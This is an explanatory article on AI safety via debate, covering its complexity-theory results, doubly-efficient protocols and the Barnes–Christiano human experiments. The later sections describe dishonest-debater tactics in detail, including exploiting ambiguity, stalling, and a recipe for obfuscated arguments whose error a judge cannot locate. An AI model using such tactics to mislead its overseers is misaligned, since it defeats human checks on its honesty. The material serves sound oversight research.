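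Irving and colleagues write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification", a training method that Christiano and others were developing. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers into an example that the model learns from. They match debate to the description of PSPACE as adversarial games of polynomial length, and amplification to its description as recursion of polynomial depth. Debate has an advantage if good subquestions are too hard for a person to think of, because an opponent trained to win will look for them.

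Later papers on debate cite the older literature. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) cite Feige and Kilian's earlier work on two competing provers, but say that research on delegating computations to a single prover inspired their own model. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) add Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer to the earlier work. They say that the three raised the question "with different terminology", and they describe refereed delegation as a similar model.

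Researchers who study delegation also made the connection in the same year. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti and colleagues trace competing provers back to Feige and his co-authors and call AI debate a related area. *Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, cites none of this older work among its seven references, but Li and colleagues cite *Refereed delegation of computation* in October 2026.

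### Cross-examination

In the halving proof, Alice writes out a complete snapshot in every round, so each snapshot must be short enough for the judge to read. If it is too long, she can only describe it, and she can change what the description means when Bob attacks it. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in debates between people, and *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020) gives a simple example with primes.

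There are four primes up to 10, but Alice claims five. She says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If Bob challenges the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and if he challenges the second, she lists 5 and 7. She can defend each list on its own, but she has counted 5 twice.

Barnes and Christiano's solution is cross-examination. Bob may question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate, which has seen nothing that happened afterwards. He asks what "between 5 and 10" means. If the copy says "above 5 and up to 10", he attacks the second count, because only 7 fits. If the copy includes both ends, he attacks the step that adds the two counts. If Alice later gives a different meaning, he shows the judge the copy's answer. The judge sees only the parts of the questioning that a debater quotes, so the rest takes none of the judge's time.

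Separate copies of a prover can replace the hash tree used in refereed delegation. Suppose a program runs for 2^40 (about a trillion) steps and uses 2^40 bits of memory. Alice couldn't write down even one snapshot of that memory for the judge, but Bob can ask a fresh copy of her for any bit of any snapshot. The copy doesn't know why he is asking, so it cannot tailor its answer to the dispute.

It is therefore as if Alice had published a table at the start, listing the answer her copies most often give for each bit at each step. Bob is a copy of the same model, so Barnes and Christiano assume that he knows the table's contents. He uses bisection to find a step where the table breaks the program's rules. That step involves only a few bits, which the judge can read. If Alice gives the judge a different value for one of them, Bob asks fresh copies for that bit until one contradicts her.

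With cross-examination, debate can decide every problem in NEXP, where the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long. One such problem is whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The map has 2^100 regions, far too many to draw, but a short program determines whether two given regions share a border. Alice claims that three colours are enough. Bob asks one copy of Alice for the colour of one region, and another copy for the colour of a neighbouring region. If the colours match, the judge runs the program to confirm that the regions share a border, and Alice loses.

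If Alice has a valid colouring, Bob can never find two neighbours with the same colour. If no valid colouring exists, any fixed set of answers must give some neighbours the same colour, and Bob has the computing power to find them. He can also catch copies that answer at random by repeating his questions. But a single copy that heard both questions could always choose a second colour that differed from the first. Deciding whether three colours are enough for maps described in this way is as hard as any problem in NEXP.

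Barnes and Christiano think that a dishonest debater might still defeat cross-examination by being evasive. They answer that a debater who won't commit to a claim when questioned should not be able to use it later, because the opponent can show the judge the refusal. In 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" more loosely, for any protocol in which one debater writes out a computation and the other points to an error. Their version has no separate copies and does not extend debate beyond PSPACE.

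### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. They conclude from the results that, in principle, a weak judge need not limit what a model can learn. This conclusion depends on idealised assumptions about the judge and about the debaters' play and computing power.

Unlike the algorithm *H*, people make mistakes. They are prone to belief bias, judging an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can achieve, but nobody knew whether people were above it. The researchers suggest remedies such as taking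 a majority vote of several judges or training people to judge better.

Length is less of a problem in theory. The theorem still holds if the judge can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of 100, much as an amateur can check that every move in a game of Go is legal and then count the score. Irving and colleagues concede that people may make more errors when they judge this way.

The assumption of optimal play is harder to satisfy. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, says that a training method reaches a class such as PSPACE if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy under which any optimal model answers correctly. The human may be unable to check the answer, and the theorem gives them a reason to trust it only if the model is guaranteed to be optimal.

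One reader of Hubinger's post objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. If so, nobody can build the optimal debaters either, and arguments about their honesty don't apply to any real system. Another reader replied that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, while people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small instance of an NP-complete problem but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P. The second reader thought it was still useful to know what would happen at the optimum.

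That is a fair defence of the theorem as a guide to designing debates, but a trained model will be at best close to optimal. Irving and colleagues hope that near-optimal debaters will sometimes miss arguments but not try to mislead, and admit that this is "far from a solid argument". Training might also cycle, with two debaters learning to be honest, forgetting how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then losing to a version that starts lying again.

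Unlimited computing power matters most to the honest side. Bob has to know the true counts to pick the right half in the prime-counting dispute. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps to count the primes below 2^*n*, which is about a thousand steps for *n* = 20, 10^15 for *n* = 100 and 10^30 for *n* = 200. Alice can make up false counts with almost no computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that theorems about unlimited debaters leave open whether dishonesty has the advantage when both sides have realistic limits.

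## Theorems in which the honest debater needs only modest computing power

To win a debate under the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may have to count all the primes below 2^200, which no real machine could do. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed protocols that avoid this problem, called doubly-efficient debate. The work appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. The honest debater does little more work than it would need to solve the problem without a debate, and it still beats an opponent with unlimited computing power. The theorems cover fewer problems, because the program in dispute may run for only polynomially many steps, while the 2018 theorem allowed exponentially many.

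### Efficient for the honest side and for the referee

Alice argues that the answer to a question is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. When the referee queries the human-judgement oracle, human raters answer. Alice and Bob predict what the raters would say. The theory assumes that both debaters can predict this accurately, but not that they will report their predictions truthfully.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a protocol by the running time of the honest provers, the running time of the referee, and the number of queries the referee makes. In a doubly-efficient protocol, an honest prover's running time is polynomial in the length of the question. The referee's running time grows at most linearly with the length of the question and of a single query. The number of queries grows more slowly than the length of the question, and ideally stays constant. The dishonest prover's running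 time is unlimited.

Limiting the honest debater's computing power but not the dishonest debater's gives a precise meaning to the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The limit excludes protocols in which an honest model could win only by searching through every possible solution. Leaving the dishonest debater unlimited makes the guarantee stronger, because nobody has to estimate how clever a liar might be.

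In terms of payoffs, the same guarantee is that if Alice's payoff is her probability of winning and the true answer is yes, she has an efficient strategy that gives her a payoff of at least *c* whatever Bob does. Self-play therefore rewards the honest side more, provided that it plays this strategy. The theorem proves that the strategy exists but not that training will find it, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues write "if training succeeds".

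Raters are needed only in training. Once the model is in use, Alice and Bob still debate each question, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that a trained model could answer without any debate.

### Bisection with limited provers

The simplest protocol is the path game, with the computation done by each party counted. Suppose a program takes *T* steps and uses *S* bits of memory. Once the provers have narrowed the dispute to one step, the referee checks it, querying the oracle once if the step requires human judgement.

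Alice only has to run the program once, since she can then look up any midpoint. Bob reruns shorter and shorter stretches, which add up to a fixed multiple of *T* steps. Simulating one step takes up to about log *T* operations, because the machine's position in its memory has about log *T* digits. Each honest prover therefore needs time proportional to *T* log *T*. The referee reads about log *T* snapshots of *S* bits each. For a program with a billion steps and 1,000 bits of memory, that is 30 snapshots, or about 30,000 bits.

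According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best known method with a single prover takes the referee time proportional to *S*², ignoring logarithmic factors, and doesn't work with an oracle. It is an open question whether time proportional to *S* would be enough.

### Writing out every step

Bisection takes a lot of work when snapshots are large. Halfway through a literature review, for example, the program's memory may hold hundreds of studies. Another protocol uses no snapshots and works like the gate-by-gate check. Alice writes a transcript of the whole run. Bob points to a step he says is wrong and to the earlier entries it depends on, and the referee checks only that step.

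If the true answer is no, any transcript that ends in yes contains a false step, which Bob finds by running the program himself and comparing. If the true answer is yes, Alice writes the correct transcript, and any step Bob names will pass the check. The provers again need time proportional to *T* log *T*. If a query to the oracle has at most *l* bits, the referee needs time proportional to *l* log *T*, because it may have to look up *l* entries and each address has about log *T* digits. The referee asks the raters at most one question, however long the transcript is.

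Brown-Cohen and colleagues class this as debate with cross-examination. Their definition lets the parties question separate copies of a debater and lets the referee read selected parts of the transcript. This protocol uses only the selective reading.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post explaining the theorems and their limits, gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but drafted laws for New York State. He included a few key phrases that gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. Checking a law drafted by an AI model would ordinarily require expert lawyers to read all of it. In a debate, an equally skilled opponent could point to the phrase that matters.

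Pointing to a clause is enough only if a rater can then see the problem. If the power comes from two clauses that are harmless separately, a rater who reads only one of them will find nothing wrong. Alice's transcript must then include the steps that work out their combined effect, so that Bob can point to a false step.

### When Alice proposes the solution

In these protocols, someone has already written the program. For the caffeine question, the program was the researcher's plan for finding, selecting and combining studies. The researcher could instead ask the model to produce a plan, justify each part of it and then carry it out. Alice's plan and justification are then a witness, the kind of short evidence that defines NP. The two sides debate a program that first checks that every part of the plan is clearly justified, then executes the plan.

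The debate then follows the transcript protocol. If no valid witness exists, the program rejects whatever Alice proposes, and Bob wins by naming a false step in her transcript, without having to show that every other witness would fail too. If a valid witness exists, Alice can win by presenting it, but the theorem assumes she already has it and counts only the work she does afterwards. In a real debate, an honest model that can't find a valid witness will lose even though one exists, so a "no" may mean only that Alice didn't find it.

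*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that Alice announces her witness at the start, so Bob and the referee learn it. It also proves an impossibility result for debates designed to keep the witness hidden, which matters if the solution is confidential.

### When raters disagree

So far the oracle has always given the same answer to the same question. Real raters may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by picking a rater at random for each query, so the oracle answers yes with some probability and the program's output is also random. The correct answer is yes if the program outputs 1 more than two thirds of the time, and no if it does so less than one third of the time.

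This brings back the problem of random simulations that Irving and colleagues left open in 2018, in which Bob cannot prove that any single coin toss was false. The 2023 protocol solves it by making Alice state probabilities instead of outcomes. For each step of the program:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry in the transcript is 1, given the earlier entries it depends on.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and drop anything before the decimal point.
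3. If the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability, the next entry is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob either accepts the step or stops the debate. He is supposed to stop it if Alice's probability is wrong.

If Bob stops the debate, the referee asks many raters the disputed question and calculates the share who answer yes. Bob wins if this share differs from Alice's probability by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise Alice wins. If the disputed step is mechanical, the referee carries it out instead. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides the outcome.

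Suppose Alice says there is a 0.75 probability that a rater would find a clear flaw in one of the caffeine studies. The two random numbers are 0.62 and 0.91. Their sum is 1.53, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.53. This is below 0.75, so the study counts as flawed and Alice drops it. If Bob believes only 40% of raters would find a flaw, he stops the debate and the question goes to the raters.

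The sum is perfectly random as long as either number is, so one honest prover is enough to guarantee a fair draw. The separate copies matter because a prover who saw the other's number first could choose its own to control the outcome.

Alice only has to say how many raters would call the study flawed, not whether it is. The protocol therefore handles disagreement between raters but not errors they share. In slides about the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this shared bias as a problem for future research, because debaters may exploit questions that people systematically get wrong.

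### Keeping small errors small

A dishonest Alice can still cheat by shifting each probability too slightly for Bob to prove it. Over *T* steps, shifts of about 1/*T* can add up to a large change in the result. The theorem therefore covers only programs that don't amplify such shifts too much.

Let *M* be the program, *O* the real raters and *O*′ any other imaginable group of raters. The program is *K*-Lipschitz if, for every question *x*,

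|P[*M* with *O* outputs 1 on *x*] − P[*M* with *O*′ outputs 1 on *x*]| < *K* × *δ*,

where *δ* is the largest difference between the two groups' probabilities of answering yes to any one query. If *K* is 2 and no answer's probability changes by more than one percentage point, the program's output probability changes by less than two points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two statistics about a population's answers to a yes-or-no question. A slight shift in each person's probability of saying yes barely changes the average, but it can greatly change the XOR, which is 1 if an odd number of people say yes and 0 otherwise. If 1,000 people are all certain to say no, the XOR is always 0. If each instead has a 0.1% chance of saying yes, the XOR is 1 about 43% of the time, so *K* must be at least 430.

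The caffeine review could behave like either. Suppose it covers 50 flawed studies, and letting in any one of them would reverse the conclusion. If all raters recognise every flaw, the conclusion stands. If each study has a 1% chance of being let in, the conclusion is reversed about 39% of the time. If a majority of three raters decides on each study, and each rater has the same 1% error rate, the conclusion is reversed only about 1.5% of the time. So a better plan can reduce *K*, at least when most raters agree.

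Every program that runs for *T* steps is *K*-Lipschitz for some *K* proportional to *T*, so the condition only matters if *K* is much smaller than *T*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the condition excludes little of value. Any survey of raters contains small errors, and if these can reverse the result, we learn little even from an honest run of the program. The argument is convincing for the XOR but less so for a contract, their own example of high-stakes text. A contract is sound only if every passage is sound, so with one rater for each passage, *K* is about as large as the number of passages.

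### Why the honest side wins

The proof allows errors of different sizes, all measured against *d*, which is 150*K* rounded up to a whole number.

Suppose the true answer is yes and Alice is honest. She estimates each probability by predicting the answers of many random raters, which almost always brings her within 1/(8*d*), or 1/1,200, of the truth. If Bob stops the debate, the referee's survey will very probably put her estimate within the tolerance of 1/(4*d*), or 1/600, and she wins. If Bob never stops it, the transcript looks exactly like a run of the program with slightly different raters. These differ from the real ones by less than 1/*d* on every question, so the *K*-Lipschitz condition limits the change in the output to 1/150. Alice therefore wins with probability at least (2/3 − 1/150) × (49/50)², or about 0.63, where (49/50)² allows for unlucky samples.

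If the true answer is no, Bob makes his own estimates and stops the debate when Alice's probability differs from his by at least 1/(2*d*), or 1/300. Alice can still make smaller shifts, but their total effect is again at most 1/150. She therefore wins with probability at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5, where the last two terms allow for sampling errors.

The theorem states these results as *c* = 3/5 and *s* = 2/5. The margin is narrow for one debate, but the majority verdict over about 130 independent debates is right about 99% of the time.

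### Twenty million answers to one question

The table gives the costs of all the protocols, leaving out constant factors.

| Protocol | Honest prover's time | Referee's time | Questions to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | constant |
| Full transcript | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | constant |
| Full transcript, Alice proposes the solution | *T* | *l* log *T* | constant |
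| Raters who disagree | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |
| Raters who disagree, Alice proposes the solution | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

The theorem for the third row gives the prover's time as *T*, but its proof only refers back to the transcript protocol, which takes *T* log *T*.

When raters disagree, the debate saves human time for long programs if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. Asking raters every question in the program takes at most *T* answers, while the debate takes a multiple of *K*². In the best case, *K* is constant and the number of answers doesn't depend on the program's length.

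That constant number is very large. In the published protocol, the referee collects *r* = 192*d*² ln 100 answers to the disputed question. This is about 20 million answers for *K* = 1 (192 × 22,500 × 4.605) and about 80 million for *K* = 2. A caffeine review might contain a few thousand judgements about studies, and asking raters to make all of them would take thousands of times fewer answers than settling one dispute this way. An honest prover must also make about 50 million predictions at each step of a 1,000-step program.

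The proof uses a general inequality to set the referee's sample size and does not optimise these numbers. Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard result, gives the same certainty with about 3.3 million answers. Most of those answers are needed because the tolerance is 1/600, and halving the tolerance quadruples the required sample. The theorem is good evidence about how the number of human answers grows with the size of the task, but not that the number would be small enough for the protocol to be practical.

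Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of this proof for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The Lean version uses different constants from the published protocol, and they advise readers to "trust the formalized constants" if unsure. The figure of 20 million applies only to the published protocol.

The Lean version also differs from the paper in taking its random draws from a built-in source, so Alice and Bob don't have to generate them together. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's description, it counts only oracle queries as time. The Lean theorem is slightly stronger because it applies the *K*-Lipschitz condition to one question at a time, while the paper requires it for all questions at once. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) called it "a fairly simple theorem" and a fun exercise to formalise.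 The main purpose of the project was to learn Lean 4.

### Counting the bits that the referee reads

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to provers with unlimited computing power in *Debate is efficient with your time*. They defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a referee must read, from the question and transcript combined, to decide correctly. They used a gate-by-gate check to show that this number is at most log₂ *s* + 3 for any problem that a circuit of *s* gates can solve.

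Their main theorem is that the problems a referee can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log *n*, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. Here *n* is the length of the question. The suffix "/poly" means that the machine also receives an advice string of polynomial length, which depends on the question's length but not its content.

One half of the theorem comes from applying the gate-by-gate check to the referee's own calculation. For the other half, suppose the referee reads *k* bits, each of which can affect where it looks next. Across all possible debates, it can look in fewer than 2^*k* different places, which is polynomial in *n* if *k* is a fixed multiple of log *n*. The provers can skip every round that the referee would never look at, so the debate has polynomial length. A table of where the referee looks next also has polynomial length and serves as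 the advice.

Similar counting shows that the referee can't read far fewer bits. If every bit of the question can affect the answer, the referee must be able to reach all *n* of them, so it must read at least about log₂ *n* bits. For a question of a million bits, this is about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that around 20 bits are enough for a question this size, however complex the problem. Their theorem doesn't quite show this, because it allows any fixed multiple of log *n*. If the referee's calculation takes *n*² gates, for example, their formula gives 43 bits.

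Small improvements to the lower bound would be major results. A proof that some problem in NP requires reading log₂ *n* + 6 bits would imply that the problem needs circuits of at least 8*n* gates. The best bound known for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

### Bits are not judgements

None of these numbers counts questions to people. Each bit the referee reads is part of an address or the value on a circuit wire, and the final check compares three values with a table for that type of gate. A person judging whether a caffeine study has a clear flaw must read a description of the study, which may be thousands of bits long. The transcript protocol would count that as one question to a rater, though it involves reading far more than 43 bits.

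The 2026 model has no human-judgement oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list adding one, along with limits on the debaters' computing power, as an open problem. The result shows that a judge need not spend much time reading the transcript, but it leaves open how long the judgements themselves would take.

The 2026 paper proves that even a referee who tosses coins must read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits of a debate if every bit of the question matters. This appears to contradict Condon and colleagues' 1995 proof that such a referee can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of bits.

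Both theorems are correct, because they count different things. The 1995 theorem counts only the bits of the debate that the referee reads, so the referee can read the whole question without adding to the count. For example, it can decide whether a string of a million bits contains an odd number of ones by counting them itself, without reading any of the debate. For the 2026 referee, every bit it reads of the string also counts, so it relies on Bob to tell it where to look, and an address among a million positions takes 20 bits. The 1995 referee also tosses coins to choose where to look in the debate, while the ordinary 2026 referee uses no randomness and has to read the location from Bob's message.

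The older method probably doesn't work with a human-judgement oracle, though it would be attractive for human judges if it did. As Drucker explains, its proof uses the PCP theorem, which shows that a referee can check a suitably written proof for any problem in NP by reading a constant number of bits. Fortnow showed in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994) that this theorem fails for some oracles. The 2023 transcript protocol doesn't rely on the PCP theorem, because Bob names the false step and one question to the oracle is then enough.

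### The price of a complete argument

In every doubly-efficient protocol, the program in dispute must consist of steps that people could check, given enough time. The transcript protocols also require Alice to write out all of those steps. The computing power the honest debater needs is modest only relative to *T*, the length of this full human-checkable computation, and a model's own way of solving the problem may be far shorter.

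*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether a model's reasoning always has a version that humans can check. The extended Church-Turing thesis holds that an ordinary computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, people could in principle follow the model's reasoning with at most a polynomial increase in length. But this increase can be enormous. If the model takes a million steps and the human-checkable version takes the square of that, Alice has to write a trillion steps. The post also considers a model that has learned a fast rule of thumb from its training data, where the human-checkable justification might be about as long as the data.

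A natural remedy is to expand only the part in dispute. Alice first writes a short transcript in steps that the model can evaluate but people can't. Bob names a false step, and Alice expands it into steps that people can check. Bob then names one of these, and the referee checks it. If the short transcript has 1,000 steps and each would expand into 1,000 more, Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million.

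This works only if Bob can tell which of the first 1,000 steps is false. When Alice had to write out her whole argument in human-checkable steps, he could always find the error by running the program himself. In the short version, some steps may be claims that neither debater can evaluate. Bob may then know that Alice's conclusion is wrong, and that at least one of her steps is false, but have no feasible way to tell which one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and none of the 2023 protocols can handle it.

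## Experiments with human debaters and errors nobody can find

Obfuscated arguments were a problem in human debates before anyone had a theorem about efficient debaters. In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew little physics. They wanted rules that would let the honest debater win almost every time, and they changed the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a way around them. By the end of 2020 they could counter most dishonest tactics, but not obfuscated arguments.

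### Physics questions for judges who are not physicists

The debaters stood in for AI models that know more than the people overseeing them. In each debate, one defended the correct answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer using any tactic that worked. Most of the debaters were researchers on the team or its contractors. According to *Writeup*, the team's first report, the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need a careful grasp of concepts but little mathematics. One problem is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and becomes that same amount of water when it melts. The team avoided questions that the debaters could answer only from observation. They had trouble with one about slinkies,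 the toy springs, because videos showed what happened but none of the debaters could explain why.

The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They read debates in which the two sides alternated statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to compare their accuracy with that of judges who had read either nothing or a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. But the workers hurried through the task, and the debates still didn't work reliably with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. The team dropped the comparisons and instead aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

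Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes how the team later screened judges from another site, Positly. The team accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The second condition ensured that the debate questions would be hard for them.

### Dishonest tactics and the rules against them

In free-flowing debates, the dishonest side could avoid its weak points. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. The team responded with a strict format. In each round, both debaters wrote two to four claims at the same time, within 250 characters, and then objected to each other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or challenge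 it, and one challenged objection became the subject of the next round. The judge decided only the last round, which was about a narrow claim, and whoever won that round won the debate.

In this format, if the claims in a round were all true but together suggested something false, the honest debater had no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round, asking which answer was better given everything both sides had just said. The honest debater could choose that question for the next round and explain why the claims didn't support the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano also asked judges to choose the better of two answers instead of deciding whether a claim was true, because some claims, such as "the King of France is bald", are neither clearly true nor clearly false.

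Ambiguous words were harder to deal with. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The debater could use whichever meaning defended the step under attack. When the debaters are AI models, cross-examining a saved copy of the debater prevents this.

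Nobody can save a copy of a person, so *Writeup* proposed two substitutes. A debater surprised by an answer could return to the point where the ambiguous phrase first appeared and replay the debate from there. Or a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer the question. The first option relies on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back.

Another tactic of dishonest debaters was to keep the debate from ending. If chance decided which side chose the next topic, one could return to the same question whenever its turn came. Barnes and Christiano therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score each time it chose the topic. Barnes explained to Daniel Filan (2021), who hosts a podcast about AI safety research, that an honest debater who pursues a real mistake will eventually expose it and regain the lost points, while a dishonest debater who pursues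 an imaginary one will keep losing points.

Debates about probabilities needed a different scoring rule. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the debater closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano used a rule that rewards accurate probabilities by scoring how much the outcome favours one debater's forecast over the other's. With natural logarithms, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of about 0.09 points.

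Another rule covers claims that depend on each other. The honest debater may know that claims A and B can't both be true, but not which is false. Giving each a 50% chance would suggest that both might be true, so the rule lets the debater give A a 50% chance and say that B has no chance if A is true.

Neither of the team's reports gives win rates for these rules or compares judges who used them with judges who did not. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. The team looked for ways debates could fail, and one convincing example was often enough to justify a new rule. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how often honest debaters win. *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) made a controlled comparison, using a much simpler format with two rounds of arguments. People answered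 about equally well with or without the arguments.

### A debate about two pipes

In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed. Its argument can be laid out as a small tree:

- Water from one pipe squirts farther than water from the other.
  - The pressure is higher in that pipe.
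    - At equal height, a fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster.
    - Applied to these pipes, this means that one has higher pressure.
  - Higher pressure makes water squirt farther.

Barnes, playing the honest side, was confident that without friction both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Friction did not appear in the dishonest side's argument, so some step in it had to be wrong, but Barnes could not find that step.

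The judge might have found the point about perpetual motion more convincing, but that would have meant weighing two whole arguments against each other. According to *Writeup*, this is unlikely to work on subjects the judge doesn't understand. Debate is supposed to avoid the need for it by reducing the disagreement to one small claim.

### How to build such an argument

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for a debater who has to defend an answer that may be false:

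1. Choose a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that it would help to support the answer if it were assumed to be true, and that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
3. Argue that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer.
4. Repeat the procedure for each part of the argument.

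The debater doesn't need to know where the error is. Let F be the false answer and A an unrelated statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater claims "A" and "if A, then F". In formal logic, exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true.

The next round splits both claims. To defend "A", the debater picks another uncertain statement, B, and claims "if B, then A" and also that this conditional implies A. To defend "if A, then F", the debater does the same with a statement C. Exactly one of the four resulting claims is false.

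| A | The other statement | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | If B, then A |
| False | B is false | "If B, then A" implies A |
| True | C is true | If C, then "if A, then F" |
| True | C is false | "If C, then 'if A, then F'" implies "if A, then F" |

If the uncertain statements are independent, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with about a 0.1% chance of being the false one. An opponent who knows that F is false still has no reason to attack one claim rather than another.

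### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a number with 2,048 binary digits, the product of two very large primes that nobody knew at the time. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater cites a fast test showing that the number is not prime, and proves that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that there is no factor below *X* and none above it.

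Strictly speaking, the second claim should stop at the number's square root. A product of two different primes always has one factor above the square root, so a claim covering everything above a smaller *X* would be obviously false. With this correction, the honest debater doesn't know which side of *X* the smaller factor is on. A debater who could always tell could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range, and so break the encryption that depends on such numbers.

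The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it contains a mistake but is too long for anyone to say where. Every step the judge checks in the honest proof will be correct, but so will almost every step the judge checks in the dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a debate. Finding a mistake in a short proof about a primality test should be much easier than finding the factors of a huge number. The honest debater could explain this to the judge, who could then treat the failure to find a mistake in the proof as evidence that there is none. Barnes and Christiano could see no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments in physics.

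### Thirty claims and 99% confidence

The team drew full argument trees for questions about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. In one tree, "yes" answers to two sub-questions are meant to imply the answer "It speeds up". The sub-questions are split further until the claims are small enough to judge. Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to locate the flaw other than checking every claim, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half contained it.

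The honest arguments were long too, so a judge who distrusted long arguments would have distrusted them as well. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. Another, which concerned three icebergs, had more than 20 claims, and only one of its branches had reached a claim that the judge could decide. Barnes and Christiano thought that the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to decide one of its claims as written.

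At the ends of the branches, the debaters hardly disagreed. In the two honest trees of about 30 claims, the largest gap between their probabilities was roughly 100% versus 96%. To favour the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in the claim, which Barnes and Christiano call "probably unreasonable". The threshold is this high because of the scoring rule. If one debater says 99.9% and the other 96%, a logarithmic rule favours the first only if the judge puts the claim's probability above about 98.9%. A layperson who has just learned what displacement means is unlikely to be that sure of a claim about icebergs.

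The examples show that people can build arguments whose flaws are hard to find, but not how reliably they can do it. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect, but had written several such arguments, looked them over and found them convincing. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "not systematically".

### Why searching fails

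Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and nobody has any clue which. If the judge checks one step at random, the dishonest debater gets away with the error in 999 debates out of 1,000. For a 90% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 900 different steps, which is almost as much work as reading the whole argument.

Halving the argument doesn't help, because a debater who doesn't know which half contains the error has to guess. An argument of 1,024 steps takes ten halvings, and the chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, the same as the chance of picking the false step at random. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, likewise concludes that the opponent "can do no better than random guessing".

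*Writeup* shows how this affects the dispute over counting primes. Suppose the debaters know the correct total for a large range but can only estimate the counts for its halves. Alice adds 8 to the total and spreads the excess evenly over the halves. Bob knows the total is wrong, but both halves look equally doubtful, so he picks one at random. Each guess roughly halves the number of errors in the range he is examining, so after three guesses he can expect one. If the debate takes 20 halvings, he has 17 more guesses to make, and his chance of ending on an error is about 1 in 131,000.

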